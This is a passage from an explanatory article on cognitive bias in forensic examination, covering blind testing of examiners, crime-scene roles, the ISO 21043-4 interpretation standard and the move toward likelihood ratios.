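Some background information comes with the evidence. A handwriting examiner may have to look at a threatening letter, and a pathologist will see the race of the person who died. Dror suggests that a pathologist could first look at X-rays without knowing the person's race and judge whether the injuries are consistent with a fall.

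Examiners can also learn about a case from ordinary office routine. The Wisconsin State Crime Laboratories accept rush requests for latent prints only when there is a serious threat to public safety from violent crime, or when a suspect is in custody and a jury trial is approaching, so an examiner who hears that a print is urgent learns something about the case. When the Houston laboratory planted invented cases among the real ones to test its staff, analysts recognised 51 of the 901 that they completed. Hundl and colleagues report that the clues included handwriting too neat for a police officer and fired evidence that looked too clean. Examiners who notice such details may also draw conclusions from a thick file or a detective's repeated phone calls.

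In some police forces, the same person collects prints at the scene and later compares them. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* accepts this arrangement but warns that examiners may learn details of the investigation at the scene. Dror would not let people compare prints they collected themselves. An examiner who works alone could follow this rule only by sending the prints to another laboratory.

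### What standards require

In June 2025, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the interpretation part of its *Forensic sciences* (2025) standard. It applies to every forensic discipline, whether an opinion comes from human judgement or a statistical model. According to the catalogue summary in iTeh Standards' *EN ISO 21043-4:2025* (2025), laboratories must reduce cognitive bias, take all task-relevant information into account, and justify and record any departure from their methods. The duty to reduce bias is general, so a laboratory can choose its own measures, from a training course to a full system of case managers.

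The standard has rules for both likelihood ratios and the safe use of categorical statements, so examiners who follow it may still need a threshold. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) goes further and recommends likelihood ratios as the logically correct framework, along with methods that laboratories have validated under casework conditions. The European guideline and the British regulator also favour likelihood ratios.

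In the United States, the Commission could only advise, and federal fingerprint examiners still report identifications. Some fingerprint examiners also attend crime scenes, while those at other agencies never hear the details of the case. NIST (2025), the federal standards institute, has called for research into whether any of these arrangements harm the outcome of criminal cases.
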